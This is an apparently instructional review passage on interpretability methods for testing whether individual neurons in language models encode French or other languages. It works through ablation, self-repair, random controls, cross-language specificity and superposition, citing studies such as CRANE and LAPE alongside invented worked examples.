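### How a German neuron came into use

The clearest evidence that detecting a language and using the detector are separate is that a German neuron became accurate well before the model came to depend on it. Quirke and colleagues tracked neuron 669 in layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the most accurate of their German detectors, across checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training). By checkpoint 13, the neuron separated German from English with an F1 of 0.9. Yet at checkpoint 20, replacing its activation with its average on English text raised the loss on German by only 0.4 per cent. By checkpoint 100, the same replacement raised the loss by more than 10 per cent.

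To find out how the model used the neuron, they separated the neuron's direct effect from its indirect effect. The direct effect comes from what the neuron adds to the final vector, which the model uses to calculate its predictions. The indirect effect comes from later layers that respond to the neuron's output.

They measured the direct effect in two runs:

1. Run the model normally and save the activations of all later layers.
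2. Run it again with the German neuron ablated, but force the later layers to keep the saved activations.

Any rise in loss must then come from removing the neuron's own contribution. To measure the indirect effect, they saved the later layers' activations from a run with the neuron ablated and inserted them into a run with the neuron intact.

Both effects were large. The neuron's output weights directly raise the scores of common German tokens but barely affect those of common English tokens. Later layers also contain neurons that recognise particular sequences of German tokens and predict how they continue, but only when the German neuron is active. Similarly, a later neuron might complete "aujourd'" as "aujourd'hui" (today) only when the French neuron is active.

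On a set of three-token German sequences, ablating the neuron more than doubled the fully trained model's loss. Quirke and colleagues selected these sequences because they depended strongly on the neuron, mostly through later layers, so the result is weak evidence about German sequences in general. They put 20 random common German tokens before each sequence to check that the model was responding to the sequence and not to the rest of the original sentence.

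The model learned to predict these sequences early in training, before it relied on the neuron for them, and barely improved at them afterwards. Quirke and colleagues don't know why the dependence developed, but they suspect that it prevents the later neurons from responding to unrelated text. This makes ablation results harder to interpret, since a model can come to need a neuron for a task it could previously perform without that neuron.

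### The audit of GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL to test both what the neurons detect and what they do. In the detection test, the 300 neurons they checked for counterexamples had a mean F1 of 0.56, with recall of 0.64 and precision of 0.50. The paper swaps the names of the last two figures.

Labels matched to neurons at random had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels contained some information. But among these 300 neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). One neuron labelled as responding to small or minor changes was about as active on major ones. The neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on".

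For the intervention tests, Huang and colleagues chose common concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which covered about 80,000 of the labelled neurons. They devised two tasks per concept, such as completing "The capital of Canada is", all of which GPT-2 XL could already solve. For each task, they made 256 random pairs of prompts and swapped activations between the two prompts in each pair. The score was the share of pairs that met the condition in the equation.

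Because MLP layers tend to spread a concept over many neurons, they swapped groups of neurons, from 1 per cent of those under test up to all of them. They chose the groups in three ways:

- by how well GPT-4's label for the concept had scored
- at random
- by how much more active a neuron was on the relevant words than on other words

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as the random ones. Only those chosen by labels about numbers did better than chance, and they still did far worse than neurons chosen by activity. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons whose activity best matched the concept, which was still hundreds of neurons, accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the output as predicted.

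The audit is therefore strong evidence against relying on GPT-4's written labels, but it doesn't show that activity is a useless guide. Antverg and Belinkov also got their best results with the ranking based on average differences. Ranking neurons by activity can probably find a group that includes some neurons the model uses, but it doesn't show which ones. Even this can fail, as it did for Le and Li's Vietnamese neurons. Most of the German detectors in Pythia-70M had no noticeable effect individually.

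None of the audit's tasks involved the language of the text, and GPT-2 XL is now a very old model. The results are a reason to test a French neuron directly, but they don't measure how often such neurons fail.

### When ablation changes nothing

A neuron may contribute to the output in the intact model even if ablating it leaves the output unchanged. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how a language model recalls facts, found that later parts of the model compensated when the researchers removed an earlier one, so the overall change in output was a poor guide to what the removed part had been doing.

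*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked for the same behaviour in individual attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, over a broad sample of training text. It found compensation in several models, though it was incomplete and varied a good deal. Part of the compensation came from a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components have written, and that cancel less when the earlier signal is missing.

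For example, suppose a French neuron directly raises the score for "heures" by 2.0, and a later neuron responds to it by lowering that score by 1.5. Ablating the French neuron removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.5. This correctly measures how much the model's output depends on the neuron, but seriously underestimates the neuron's direct contribution of 2.0.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent repair works like this, with later neurons that were already opposing the signal before the ablation. They describe a later neuron's contribution to the answer as

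contribution = constant + slope × dose

where the dose is the strength of the earlier neuron's signal on the scale above. If the slope is −0.5 and the constant is 0.2, the later neuron contributes −0.3 in the intact model and +0.7 when the earlier neuron's signal is fully reversed. It seems to come to the rescue, although it has followed the same rule all along.

In four models, 68 of the 81 later components tested had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those 68 opposed the earlier signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. But the output weights of all 81 components promote or suppress words about truth or falsity, and the models' only task was to judge whether statements were true. The study doesn't rule out genuine backups elsewhere, meaning neurons that become active only when another is silent.

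The researcher can check for compensation by measuring the French neuron's direct effect with the later layers held at their normal values, as in the German study. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, something later in the model is probably offsetting it. The researcher can then ablate the French neuron together with the later neurons that changed most. The weights can help identify these neurons, since Ahmad and colleagues found that a later component tended to respond more strongly if its input weights were closely aligned with the earlier neuron's output weights.

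### When the output changes for the wrong reason

Interventions can also make a neuron look more important than it is. If a researcher sets the French neuron to 31 on English text, later layers receive a vector unlike any they received in training. The model may then output French or nonsense, but neither result shows what the neuron does at its normal activation of 4.

Keeping the neuron within its usual range reduces this risk but does not remove it. An activation of 4 is normal on French text, where the other neurons also have activations typical of French. If only this neuron is set to 4 during an English run, the combination is unusual even though each value is ordinary on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push a model's internal values outside their natural distribution.

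*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such a change can produce exactly the expected output through a route the model doesn't normally use. Its examples concern directions, not single neurons. A version with two numbers is enough to show the mechanism.

Suppose a layer's activations are (2, 0) on French and (0, 0) on English. The first number differs between the languages, but no later layer uses it. Raising the second number would make the model write French, but it is zero on both inputs. A researcher takes the French activations' component along the diagonal direction, which weights both numbers equally, and swaps it into the English activations. They become (1, 1), and because the second number has risen, the model writes French. The researcher concludes that the diagonal direction represents French, although the model normally uses neither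 number to choose its language.

This matters most for SAE features and other learned directions. A single neuron is less susceptible, because swapping it changes only one activation. But something similar could happen if two neurons in the same layer are both active on French and their effects on the output cancel. Changing only one of them would then alter the output, even though the two together have no effect. To check for this, the researcher can swap the activations of the whole layer. If that has no effect but swapping the single neuron does, cancellation is a likely explanation.

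Researchers disagree about how often such misleading routes occur in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists several ways to limit the distortion, including resampling activations from real inputs and choosing ablation values that disturb the model as little as possible. It also uses cases where the correct answer is known to test methods for detecting harmful distortion. For a single French neuron, it is useful to check whether the effect appears with small changes in activation and grows steadily within the natural range. An effect that appears only beyond that range is weak evidence that the model uses the neuron on real text.

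### Evidence from newer models

In newer models, a single neuron can have a large effect on a narrow task. Ahmad and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to judge pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in only one fact. When they replaced the value of one neuron in layer 18 with its value on the opposite statement, the model's preference for the correct answers fell from 7.78 to 3.67. This neuron accounted for 52.7 per cent of the preference. In models from the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, two neurons together accounted for 54 to 57 per cent.

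The researchers had first noticed these neurons because their activations separated true statements from false ones especially sharply, so in this case they did find neurons that the model used by looking at activations. But the task calls for a single word at a fixed place in the prompt, and the researchers included only pairs that the model had judged correctly. French affects nearly every token of a text, so we have little reason to expect one neuron to account for half of a model's French.

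The recent evidence on French concerns groups of neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* selected 2,972 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and assigned each to one of seven languages. Replacing each activation in the French group with its average on the other languages raised the loss by at least 0.6 on French Wikipedia text and at least 0.7 on a second collection of French text. A rise of 0.6 cuts the typical probability of the correct next token by almost half.

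The same study found that its English group raised the loss on English Wikipedia by 1.47, while the groups chosen by two earlier methods had no measurable effect. Those methods ignore negative activations, but some of the English neurons have their distinctive values there. A search for French neurons could fail in the same way.

Verma and colleagues found that the neurons their method still selected after they changed the script or shuffled the words were more important for generating text than the neurons it no longer selected. A neuron that still responds to French without accents, or with the words in the wrong order, is therefore a more promising candidate for ablation than one that stops responding. They did not find a small group of neurons whose manipulation selectively disrupted grammatical structure, although classifiers could read such structure from the model's activations.

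## Testing whether the effect is specific to French

If ablating a neuron makes the model worse at predicting French, the model uses the neuron for French. But it may rely on the neuron just as much for every other language. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) estimated each model parameter's importance for three languages, and treated the parameters that mattered for all three as a shared core. A test on French text alone can't distinguish a French neuron from a neuron in such a core.

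### The comparison to make

The researcher ablates the candidate and measures the rise in loss on French and on several other languages. The useful figure is the gap between French and whichever other language suffers most:

gap = rise on French − rise on the most affected other language

The researcher then repeats the experiment with random controls and subtracts their average gap:

specific effect = candidate's gap − average gap of the random controls

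The table shows invented rises in loss, in per cent.

| Neuron ablated | French | Spanish | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 8.0 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Neuron that matters in every language | 8.0 | 7.9 | 8.2 | −0.2 |
| Neuron that matters only for French | 8.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.7 |
| Average of 99 random controls | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

All three named neurons look the same on French. If the researcher compared French only with English, the candidate would have a gap of 7.9 and look like a French neuron. With Spanish included, the gap is 2.0 and the specific effect is 2.1, so most of the damage to French also occurs in Spanish. This suggests that the neuron has a role in Romance languages, perhaps a somewhat larger one in French. If that is right, ablation should also raise the loss on Italian, Portuguese and Catalan by several per cent.

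The random controls have a slightly negative gap because the formula subtracts the worst result among the other languages. Even if a neuron affects all languages equally, measurement noise will usually make one of the others look worse than French. Adding languages increases this bias, so the researcher has to calculate the gap with the same languages for the controls as for the neuron being tested.

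The comparison languages should include those most likely to show an effect as large as the one on French. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found that French shares LAPE neurons with Italian and Portuguese, and with Haitian Creole, which takes much of its vocabulary from French.

Averaging over the other languages can also hide an effect on a closely related language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* scores selectivity by dividing the average rise in loss on the target languages by the average rise on the others. Suppose ablation raises the loss by 1.2 on French, 0.6 on Spanish and nothing on five other languages. The average rise on the six non-French languages is 0.1, so the ratio is 12, even though the effect on French is only twice the effect on Spanish.

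The same study has a real case similar to the invented candidate, but with Chinese and Japanese. It found 232 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that belonged to both languages. Replacing their activations with averages from the other languages raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Anyone who had tested Chinese but not Japanese could have called them Chinese neurons. The study also found 129 neurons shared by French and Spanish, compared with 780 for French alone, but ablating the shared ones had only a marginal effect.

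### Choosing fair controls

The control neurons should fire about as often on French as the candidate does, because ablating a random neuron that hardly ever fires will hardly change anything. They should also make a similar contribution to the token's vector when they fire. The size of that contribution is the activation multiplied by the length of the neuron's output-weight vector. If two neurons both have an activation of 4, but their output-weight vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 0.05, ablating the first changes the token's vector ten times as much as ablating the second.

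Most neurons that fire often on French also fire often on other languages, so removing these controls will tend to affect all languages. This is intended, because the controls show how much damage to expect from removing an equally active neuron with no special connection to French.

Published studies use simpler controls, but even these can change the conclusion. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) zeroed units that seemed important for grammar and compared the result with zeroing random units, drawn five times. Zeroing the selected attention and MLP units together lowered accuracy on a grammar test by about 3 per cent, while zeroing random units lowered it by less than 1 per cent. Zeroing selected entries in the vectors that pass between layers also lowered accuracy, but zeroing random entries lowered it almost as much, so the drop is little evidence that the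 selected entries are especially important for grammar.

Verma and colleagues compared ablating neurons selected by LAPE with ablating random sets of the same size, using 100 sentences per language. Ablating the neurons that LAPE still selected after word shuffling did far more damage than ablating the random sets, while ablating the others sometimes had the opposite effect.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* uses random neurons as a control, matching the number of neurons in each layer and the size of the change. If replacing a French neuron's activation moves it by two standard deviations, the matched random neuron also moves by two of its own standard deviations. Changing the random neurons raised the loss on French by 0.021, compared with 1.208 for the French neurons. Averaged over seven languages, the controls raised the loss by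 0.013 on the target language and by the same amount on the others, so their effect was not specific to any language.

This control doesn't match firing rates, and two standard deviations can mean very different amounts of output in different neurons. The mismatch is unlikely to explain a 58-fold difference on French, but it could matter a good deal for a single neuron that raises the loss by 1 or 2 per cent.

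### Rare firings outside French

A neuron can have a large gap only because it fires more often on French. Suppose it fires on 90 per cent of French tokens and 1 per cent of English ones, and ablating it raises the loss by 0.3 wherever it fires. The average rise is 0.27 on French and 0.003 on English, even though ablation has the same effect in both languages wherever the neuron fires.

The researcher can test whether the neuron has a role outside French by measuring the change in loss only on tokens near where it fires in English text. An effect on the prediction of French surnames would fit an amended French label, while an effect on chemical formulas would mean that the neuron also has a function unrelated to French.

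### The same content and a fair unit

Testing on parallel text, which gives the same sentences in each language, removes differences in content. If the French text consisted of novels and the Spanish text of recipes, a neuron that helps the model predict narrative would appear to have a French-specific effect. If the test uses questions, the passages, answer choices and instructions should also be parallel across languages.

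The result in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* holds on both Wikipedia and FLORES+, which is one reason to trust its language groups. In Aya-23-8B, a model designed for many languages, ablating the French group raised the loss on French by 1.99 on Wikipedia and 3.20 on FLORES+. Wikipedia articles differ in subject from one language to another, but FLORES+ sentences cover the same subjects in every language, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the increase on FLORES+.

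Even with parallel text, the choice of unit can change which language appears more affected. Suppose the model's loss is 2.0 on French and 3.0 on Spanish, and it rises by 8 per cent (0.16) on French and 6 per cent (0.18) on Spanish. The rise is larger for French in percentage terms but larger for Spanish in absolute terms. It is best to choose one unit before the experiment and report the results in both.

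The tokeniser causes a similar problem, because it may split a sentence into 20 tokens and its translation into 30. If the loss rises by 0.1 per token, the total rises by 2 for the first sentence and 3 for the second. Since both sentences have the same meaning, it is usually fairer to compare the total rise per sentence.

### What CRANE found

Besides the Vietnamese neurons in LLaMA2-7B, Le and Li tested a group for English and a group for Chinese. They estimated each neuron's contribution by tracing the model's output back through the network. For each language, they preferred neurons whose contributions were unusually concentrated in a few texts. They measured accuracy on one test per language.

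They summarise the results in a score called LangSpec-F1. It borrows the terms precision and recall, but applies them to the damage from ablation instead of to a neuron's firing:

precision = target drop / (target drop + largest drop on another language)

recall = target drop / original target score

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a score improves after ablation, the formula counts the drop as zero. For the Vietnamese group, the drop is 0.149 on Vietnamese and 0.106 on English, the more affected of the other two languages. Precision is therefore 0.149/0.255, or 0.58. Recall is 0.149/0.372, or 0.40, and the final score is 0.47.

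| Neurons set to zero | English score | Chinese score | Vietnamese score | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.458 | 0.347 | 0.372 | – |
| LAPE, English | 0.458 | 0.335 | 0.371 | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 0.459 | 0.341 | 0.378 | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.455 | 0.338 | 0.383 | 0.000 |
| CRANE, English | 0.348 | 0.280 | 0.281 | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 0.437 | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.078 |
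| CRANE, Vietnamese | 0.352 | 0.282 | 0.223 | 0.475 |
| Random, for English | 0.425 | 0.318 | 0.368 | 0.127 |
| Random, for Chinese | 0.438 | 0.317 | 0.360 | 0.153 |
| Random, for Vietnamese | 0.449 | 0.327 | 0.360 | 0.060 |

The Vietnamese group gives the best evidence of specificity, although zeroing it also lowered the English and Chinese scores a lot. Zeroing the English group cut the English and Vietnamese scores by about 24 per cent each, so its effect was hardly specific to English. Zeroing the Chinese group lowered the Vietnamese score by 0.038 and the Chinese score by only 0.016.

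The Chinese group also has a lower LangSpec-F1 than the random group, 0.078 against 0.153. This contradicts the paper's statement that CRANE outscored the random baseline in every language and test setting.

Unlike LangSpec-F1, the specific effect defined earlier subtracts the result for random neurons. Calculated from the table's underlying figures, it is 5.1 percentage points for Vietnamese, 1.4 for English and −3.2 for Chinese. The English result is weak evidence because it is small and each language has only one random group.

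Random groups of neurons can also score well, so a high score alone doesn't show that a group is specific to one language. In a second experiment, GPT-4o rated the model's written answers from 1 to 10. The random group for English had a LangSpec-F1 of 0.44, not far below the 0.53 for CRANE's English group.

### Different tests and the effect of guessing

The English and Chinese scores come from MMLU and C-Eval, which ask questions from school and professional subjects. The Vietnamese score comes from Belebele, which asks questions about a short passage. Ablating neurons that help the model find information in a passage could therefore lower the Vietnamese score more than the others, even if those neurons had nothing to do with Vietnamese.

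Each question in all three tests has four possible answers, so guessing gives a score of about 0.25. The intact model scored 0.122 above that level on Vietnamese and 0.208 above it on English. A drop of 0.10 would therefore remove most of the model's above-chance score in Vietnamese, but only about half of it in English. The next table shows the share of the above-chance score that ablation removed in the CRANE results.

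| CRANE group | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% | 69% | 75% |
| Chinese | 10% | 16% | 31% |
| Vietnamese | 51% | 67% | all |

By this measure, the English group damaged English the least. The Vietnamese group still damaged Vietnamese the most, but the Vietnamese score fell to about the level of guessing, so the test can't show how much worse the model became beyond that point.

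The clearest evidence for the Vietnamese group comes from LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a further-trained version of the model, in which Le and Li zeroed the same neurons without selecting them again. The Vietnamese score fell from 0.407 to 0.287, losing about 77 per cent of its above-chance portion, while English lost 13 per cent and Chinese 22 per cent. However, the table for this experiment has no random control.

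Using the same test in every language would avoid much of this difficulty. Belebele has the same passages and questions in many languages, and *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* used it in seven. Ablating its French group of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the French score by 5.0 percentage points. Ablating one language's group never lowered the score in another language by more than 2.4 points. On translated arithmetic problems, ablating the French group lowered the French score by 11.6 points.

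### Whether LAPE neurons matter

In the CRANE experiment, zeroing the LAPE neurons changed no score by more than 0.012, while zeroing random groups lowered the English score by as much as 0.033. A likely reason the random groups did more harm is that Le and Li matched them to the LAPE neurons only by number and position in the network. LAPE neurons tend to be quiet in most languages, while random neurons are often active in all of them, so zeroing the random ones changes more of the computation.

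Other results are less negative. Tang and colleagues originally reported that switching off its neurons made a model worse in the chosen language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* repeated the test on several newer models. These are its results for setting the French LAPE neurons to zero:

| Model | French LAPE neurons | Rise in loss on French |
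|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 822 | 0.12 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 539 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 667 | 1.46 |

In Qwen3-4B, a rise of 1.46 means the typical probability of the correct next token falls to less than a quarter of its original value. So the finding that LAPE neurons hardly matter doesn't hold for every model.

Accuracy tests can also miss effects that show up in the loss. When the study replaced the activations of the French LAPE neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with averages from other languages, the loss on French rose by 0.14, but the Belebele score fell by only 0.67 points, or six questions out of 900. Accuracy doesn't change when a correct answer becomes slightly less probable but is still the most probable option.

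### Reading French and writing French

Even if an effect is confined to French, it may involve only part of what the model does with French. For example, a model might lose the tendency to write French but still understand it.

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026) tested this by suppressing a single French SAE feature in Google's Gemma 3. This suppressed the model's production of French but left its comprehension of French and its MMLU score intact. The paper concludes that such interventions change what a model tends to write without removing its knowledge. "A feature for writing French" would therefore be a better label than "the French feature".

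The usual loss test can't separate these possibilities, because predicting a French text rewards both knowing French and expecting the next word to be French. The loss on a French word is the sum of two terms:

loss = −ln P(next word is French) − ln P(this word, given that it is French)

Suppose the intact model gives French words a total probability of 0.98 after "Le train part à huit", and half of that goes to "heures". The loss is −ln 0.49, or 0.71. After ablation, the total for French words falls to 0.40, but half of it still goes to "heures". The loss more than doubles, to −ln 0.20, or 1.61, although the relative probabilities of the French words are unchanged.

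In practice, the researcher can only estimate the two terms, since some words belong to several languages. Tasks that require only reading or only writing provide a second check:

| Task | Model reads French | Model writes French |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in English about a French passage | Yes | No |
| Translate from French into English | Yes | No |
| Translate from English into French | No | Yes |
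| Continue a French story | Yes | Yes |

If ablation only reduces the tendency to write French, the scores should fall on the last two tasks and stay the same on the first two. Running the tasks in Spanish and Italian as well would show whether the effect on writing is specific to French.

Earlier work fits the idea that some SAE features control output. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing one feature in one layer of Gemma models shifted the output from English into other languages, including French, in up to 90 per cent of cases. Deng and colleagues found that ablating French features in Gemma 2 2B raised loss much more on French than on other languages. Ablating several together raised the French loss by more than their separate effects would suggest, but this did not happen with other languages. Because they measured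 loss, this result could reflect damage to reading, writing or both.

The survival of comprehension in Gemma 3 doesn't mean that no SAE feature contributes to it. Several features may share the work, so that the model can do without any one of them. An autoencoder also leaves out part of the original activation vector. Qian and Scherrer measure how much it keeps as

fidelity = 1 − length of the error / length of the original vector

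If the original vector has length 10 and the error has length 2, fidelity is 0.8. Changing a feature can't show what the missing part of the vector does, so some of the model's French comprehension could depend on that part.

### When training separates languages

In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) asked when a model develops neurons whose removal harms its performance on one kind of text but not on the rest. They compared four kinds of text (English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code) with four groups of school subjects, such as biomedical science and the humanities. They used three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

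A neuron's share for one kind of text was the average size of its activation on that text, ignoring the sign, divided by the total of its averages for all four kinds. A neuron with averages of 7, 1, 1 and 1 would have a share of 0.7 for the first kind. Between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons had a share above 0.6 for one language or for code. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share that high for a school subject.

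They then ranked neurons by their share for each kind of text and set the top 2 per cent to zero. They left out the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest average activity overall, because removing those makes the model worse on all kinds of text. They subtracted the rise in loss caused by zeroing the same number of random neurons.

| Model | Average effect on the matching text | Average effect on other text |
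|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 0.006 |

Negative values mean that the selected neurons did less damage than the random ones. A rise of 3.37 divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 29, so these effects are very large. The paper also gives ratios of up to 595 to 1 between the two columns, but these are high mainly because the second column is close to zero, so the differences are easier to interpret.

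For school subjects, the damage to the matching subject was at most 2.4 times the average damage to the others. Yet a simple classifier could identify the subject from the models' activations more than 85 per cent of the time. The models encode the subject without a group of neurons that is necessary only for that subject.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training text. Chinese and English use largely different tokens, so training on Chinese can adjust some parameters without changing those that English needs. Questions about biology and physics, by contrast, share most of their vocabulary and grammar. If they are right, French should be easier to separate from Chinese than from Spanish, and harder to separate from English than Chinese is.

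The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, because the three models were already trained. A direct test would be to train models on texts whose vocabularies overlap to different degrees. The study also used loss for languages but multiple-choice accuracy for subjects, which may account for some of the contrast.

Another weakness of the language comparison is that the English text came from Wikipedia, while the Spanish and Chinese came from a collection of translations. This makes the comparison with English less reliable, but it probably doesn't explain why the effect of the Spanish neurons didn't extend to Chinese, since the Spanish and Chinese texts came from the same collection. The comparison also included no language closely related to Spanish, so the "Spanish" neurons could be neurons for Romance languages.

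The study used only one random group for each combination of model and number of neurons. On 150 arithmetic problems, zeroing the random group lowered accuracy from 37.3 to 29.3 per cent in Llama but raised it from 30.7 to 36.0 per cent in Qwen. Because the results vary this much, several random groups would give a more reliable baseline.

Zeroing the neurons for computer code lowered accuracy on the same problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than zeroing random neurons did, even though the questions were in English. The language comparison did not show this effect. A group of neurons can be highly specific in a comparison of kinds of text and still matter for an unexpected task.

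### Where the results conflict

Armstrong and colleagues found very large, specific effects from neurons chosen by their activity, while Le and Li found that neurons chosen this way barely mattered. The two studies differ in their models, numbers of neurons and measurements. They also define activity differently. LAPE counts how often a neuron's activation is positive, while Armstrong and colleagues use its average size, including negative values. The number of neurons probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* found more selective effects than LAPE with the same number of neurons.

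In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found a different conflict by changing how they selected neurons within one study. They tested 17 models on Chinese and English sentences with the same content. They first ranked each neuron by its estimated effect on the loss and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. Zeroing the Chinese neurons damaged Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but zeroing the English neurons clearly damaged English more than Chinese in only five.

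When they ranked neurons by the difference in activity instead, the pattern changed. The Chinese and English effects were each clear in seven of the nine models tested this way. Whether a model appears to have separate English neurons can therefore depend on how the researcher looks for them.

Wu and colleagues also added the two effects, and the sum was clearly positive in all 17 models. But the sum can be positive even when one of the effects is negative. Suppose zeroing the French neurons raises the loss by 8 on French and 2 on English, while zeroing the English neurons raises it by 4 on French and 3 on English. The French effect is 6, the English effect is −1, and their sum is 5. The languages seem separate if we look only at the sum, even though the supposed English neurons matter more for French than for English.

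Wu and colleagues may have missed some effects on English because they ablated neurons by setting their activations to zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compared this method with replacing activations with their averages from other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the English neurons raised the loss on English by only 0.01, while using the averages raised it by 1.47, because many of these neurons are already close to zero on English. The difference was smaller for French neurons, with increases of 0.30 and 1.21. A researcher who finds no French-specific effect with zeroing should therefore repeat the comparison using averages from other languages for both the French neurons and the random controls.

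## Whether a single neuron is the right thing to label

Most of the large effects on French described so far came from changing hundreds or thousands of neurons together. A candidate could pass every earlier test and still be one of many neurons with similar roles. It could also belong to a group that represents French only when several of its neurons are active at once. Calling the candidate "the French neuron" implies that neither is true, which requires evidence about the model's other neurons as well as the candidate.

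### How three neurons pick out one phrase

The three "social security" neurons mentioned at the start came from a search by Gurnee and colleagues for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms, such as "prime factors". For "social security", they wanted neurons that fire on "security" after "social" but not when either word appears without the other. Many single neurons detected their term almost perfectly on the probing data. On a much wider collection of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than on the original term.

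Adding up the activations of three such neurons solves the problem, as these invented numbers show.

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| social media | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| prime factors | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| magnetic field | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| side effect | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

No threshold on any one of the three neurons isolates "social security", because each neuron activates more strongly on some other text. A threshold of 7 on the sum of their activations does isolate it, because "social security" is the only phrase that strongly activates all three. Other combinations of neurons can represent other phrases.

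The method works well for phrases because only one two-token phrase can end at a given token, so "prime factors" and "magnetic field" never activate neurons A and B at the same time. If they did, the sum would reach 11 and look like "social security".

Properties of whole passages often occur together. Suppose three neurons all respond to French, but one also responds to recipes, another to questions and the third to dialogue. An English conversation about how long to boil an egg could activate all three, just as French text would. Gurnee's group suggests that models may give a property like French its own neuron to avoid such interference. This would make a single French neuron more plausible than a single "social security" neuron, but it is a hypothesis about why the neurons respond as they do.

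A candidate from an early layer needs a particularly thorough search for unrelated triggers, because neurons in the first quarter of the layers tended to have large input weights and strongly negative constants, as an idealised model of superposition predicts. The neurons that seemed to respond to a whole context were mostly in the middle layers.

### Adding neurons to the probe

To test whether French is spread over several neurons, a researcher can train probes on 1, 2, 4 or more neurons and compare their F1 scores. Gurnee and colleagues went from 256 neurons down to one, retraining at each step on the neurons with the largest weights. The researcher should also exclude the candidate neuron, find the best one that remains, then exclude that one and repeat. Otherwise, a search for the smallest useful set may leave out neurons that duplicate one already in the set.

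The table shows invented F1 scores for three possible outcomes.

| Interpretation | Candidate alone | Best other neuron | Best ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate stands out | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Many neurons detect French | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| French is spread over several neurons | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

A large gain from extra neurons could come from superposition, or from separate neurons for French nouns, verbs and conjunctions that together cover most French text. The separate neurons would fire on different tokens, while neurons that share a feature in superposition would fire on the same ones.

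A combination of properties is harder to distinguish from superposition. A probe for French legal text might need one neuron for French and another for law, and both would fire on the same tokens. The best clue is what else each neuron fires on. If one also fires on French novels and the other on English contracts, each has a clear meaning. If they also fire on chemical formulas and football scores, superposition is more likely.

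Excluding a neuron from a probe doesn't change the model. A different test is to ablate the neuron while the model runs, then use a probe to detect French in a later layer. The probe will nearly always succeed, because a token such as "était" reveals the language by itself. Testing only tokens that exist in both French and English, such as "page" and "table", is more informative, because the probe then has to rely on what the model has carried over from the context. If the probe still succeeds, information about the language is reaching the later layer without passing through the ablated neuron.

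### Ablating neurons together

The same comparison of one neuron with several is necessary for behaviour. For two neurons, A and B, a researcher can calculate

interaction = rise in loss without both − rise without A − rise without B

These invented figures are rises in the loss on French, in per cent.

| How the model uses A and B | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
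| Each contributes separately | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both are necessary | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

A positive interaction means the neurons can compensate for each other's loss. This could explain why ablating one French neuron had so little effect in the larger Pythia model, but confirming this would require ablating that model's French neurons together.

The researcher can extend the test to sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons and compare each with random sets of the same size. If the damage to the model's French levels off after ten neurons, "a group of about ten French neurons" is a reasonable description. If the damage keeps growing and the model starts to get worse at other languages, the neurons added later probably have wider roles.

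### What the neurons of Llama 3.1 do

Superposition has led many researchers to expect that explanations in terms of neurons would involve far too many of them, and to use SAE features instead. Arora and colleagues tested this expectation on Llama 3.1 8B with sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". They ranked units by their estimated contribution to the choice, kept those at the top and replaced the rest with their averages. With the preference for the correct verb as the score,

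faithfulness = (score with only the kept units − score with no units) / (score of the intact model − score with no units)

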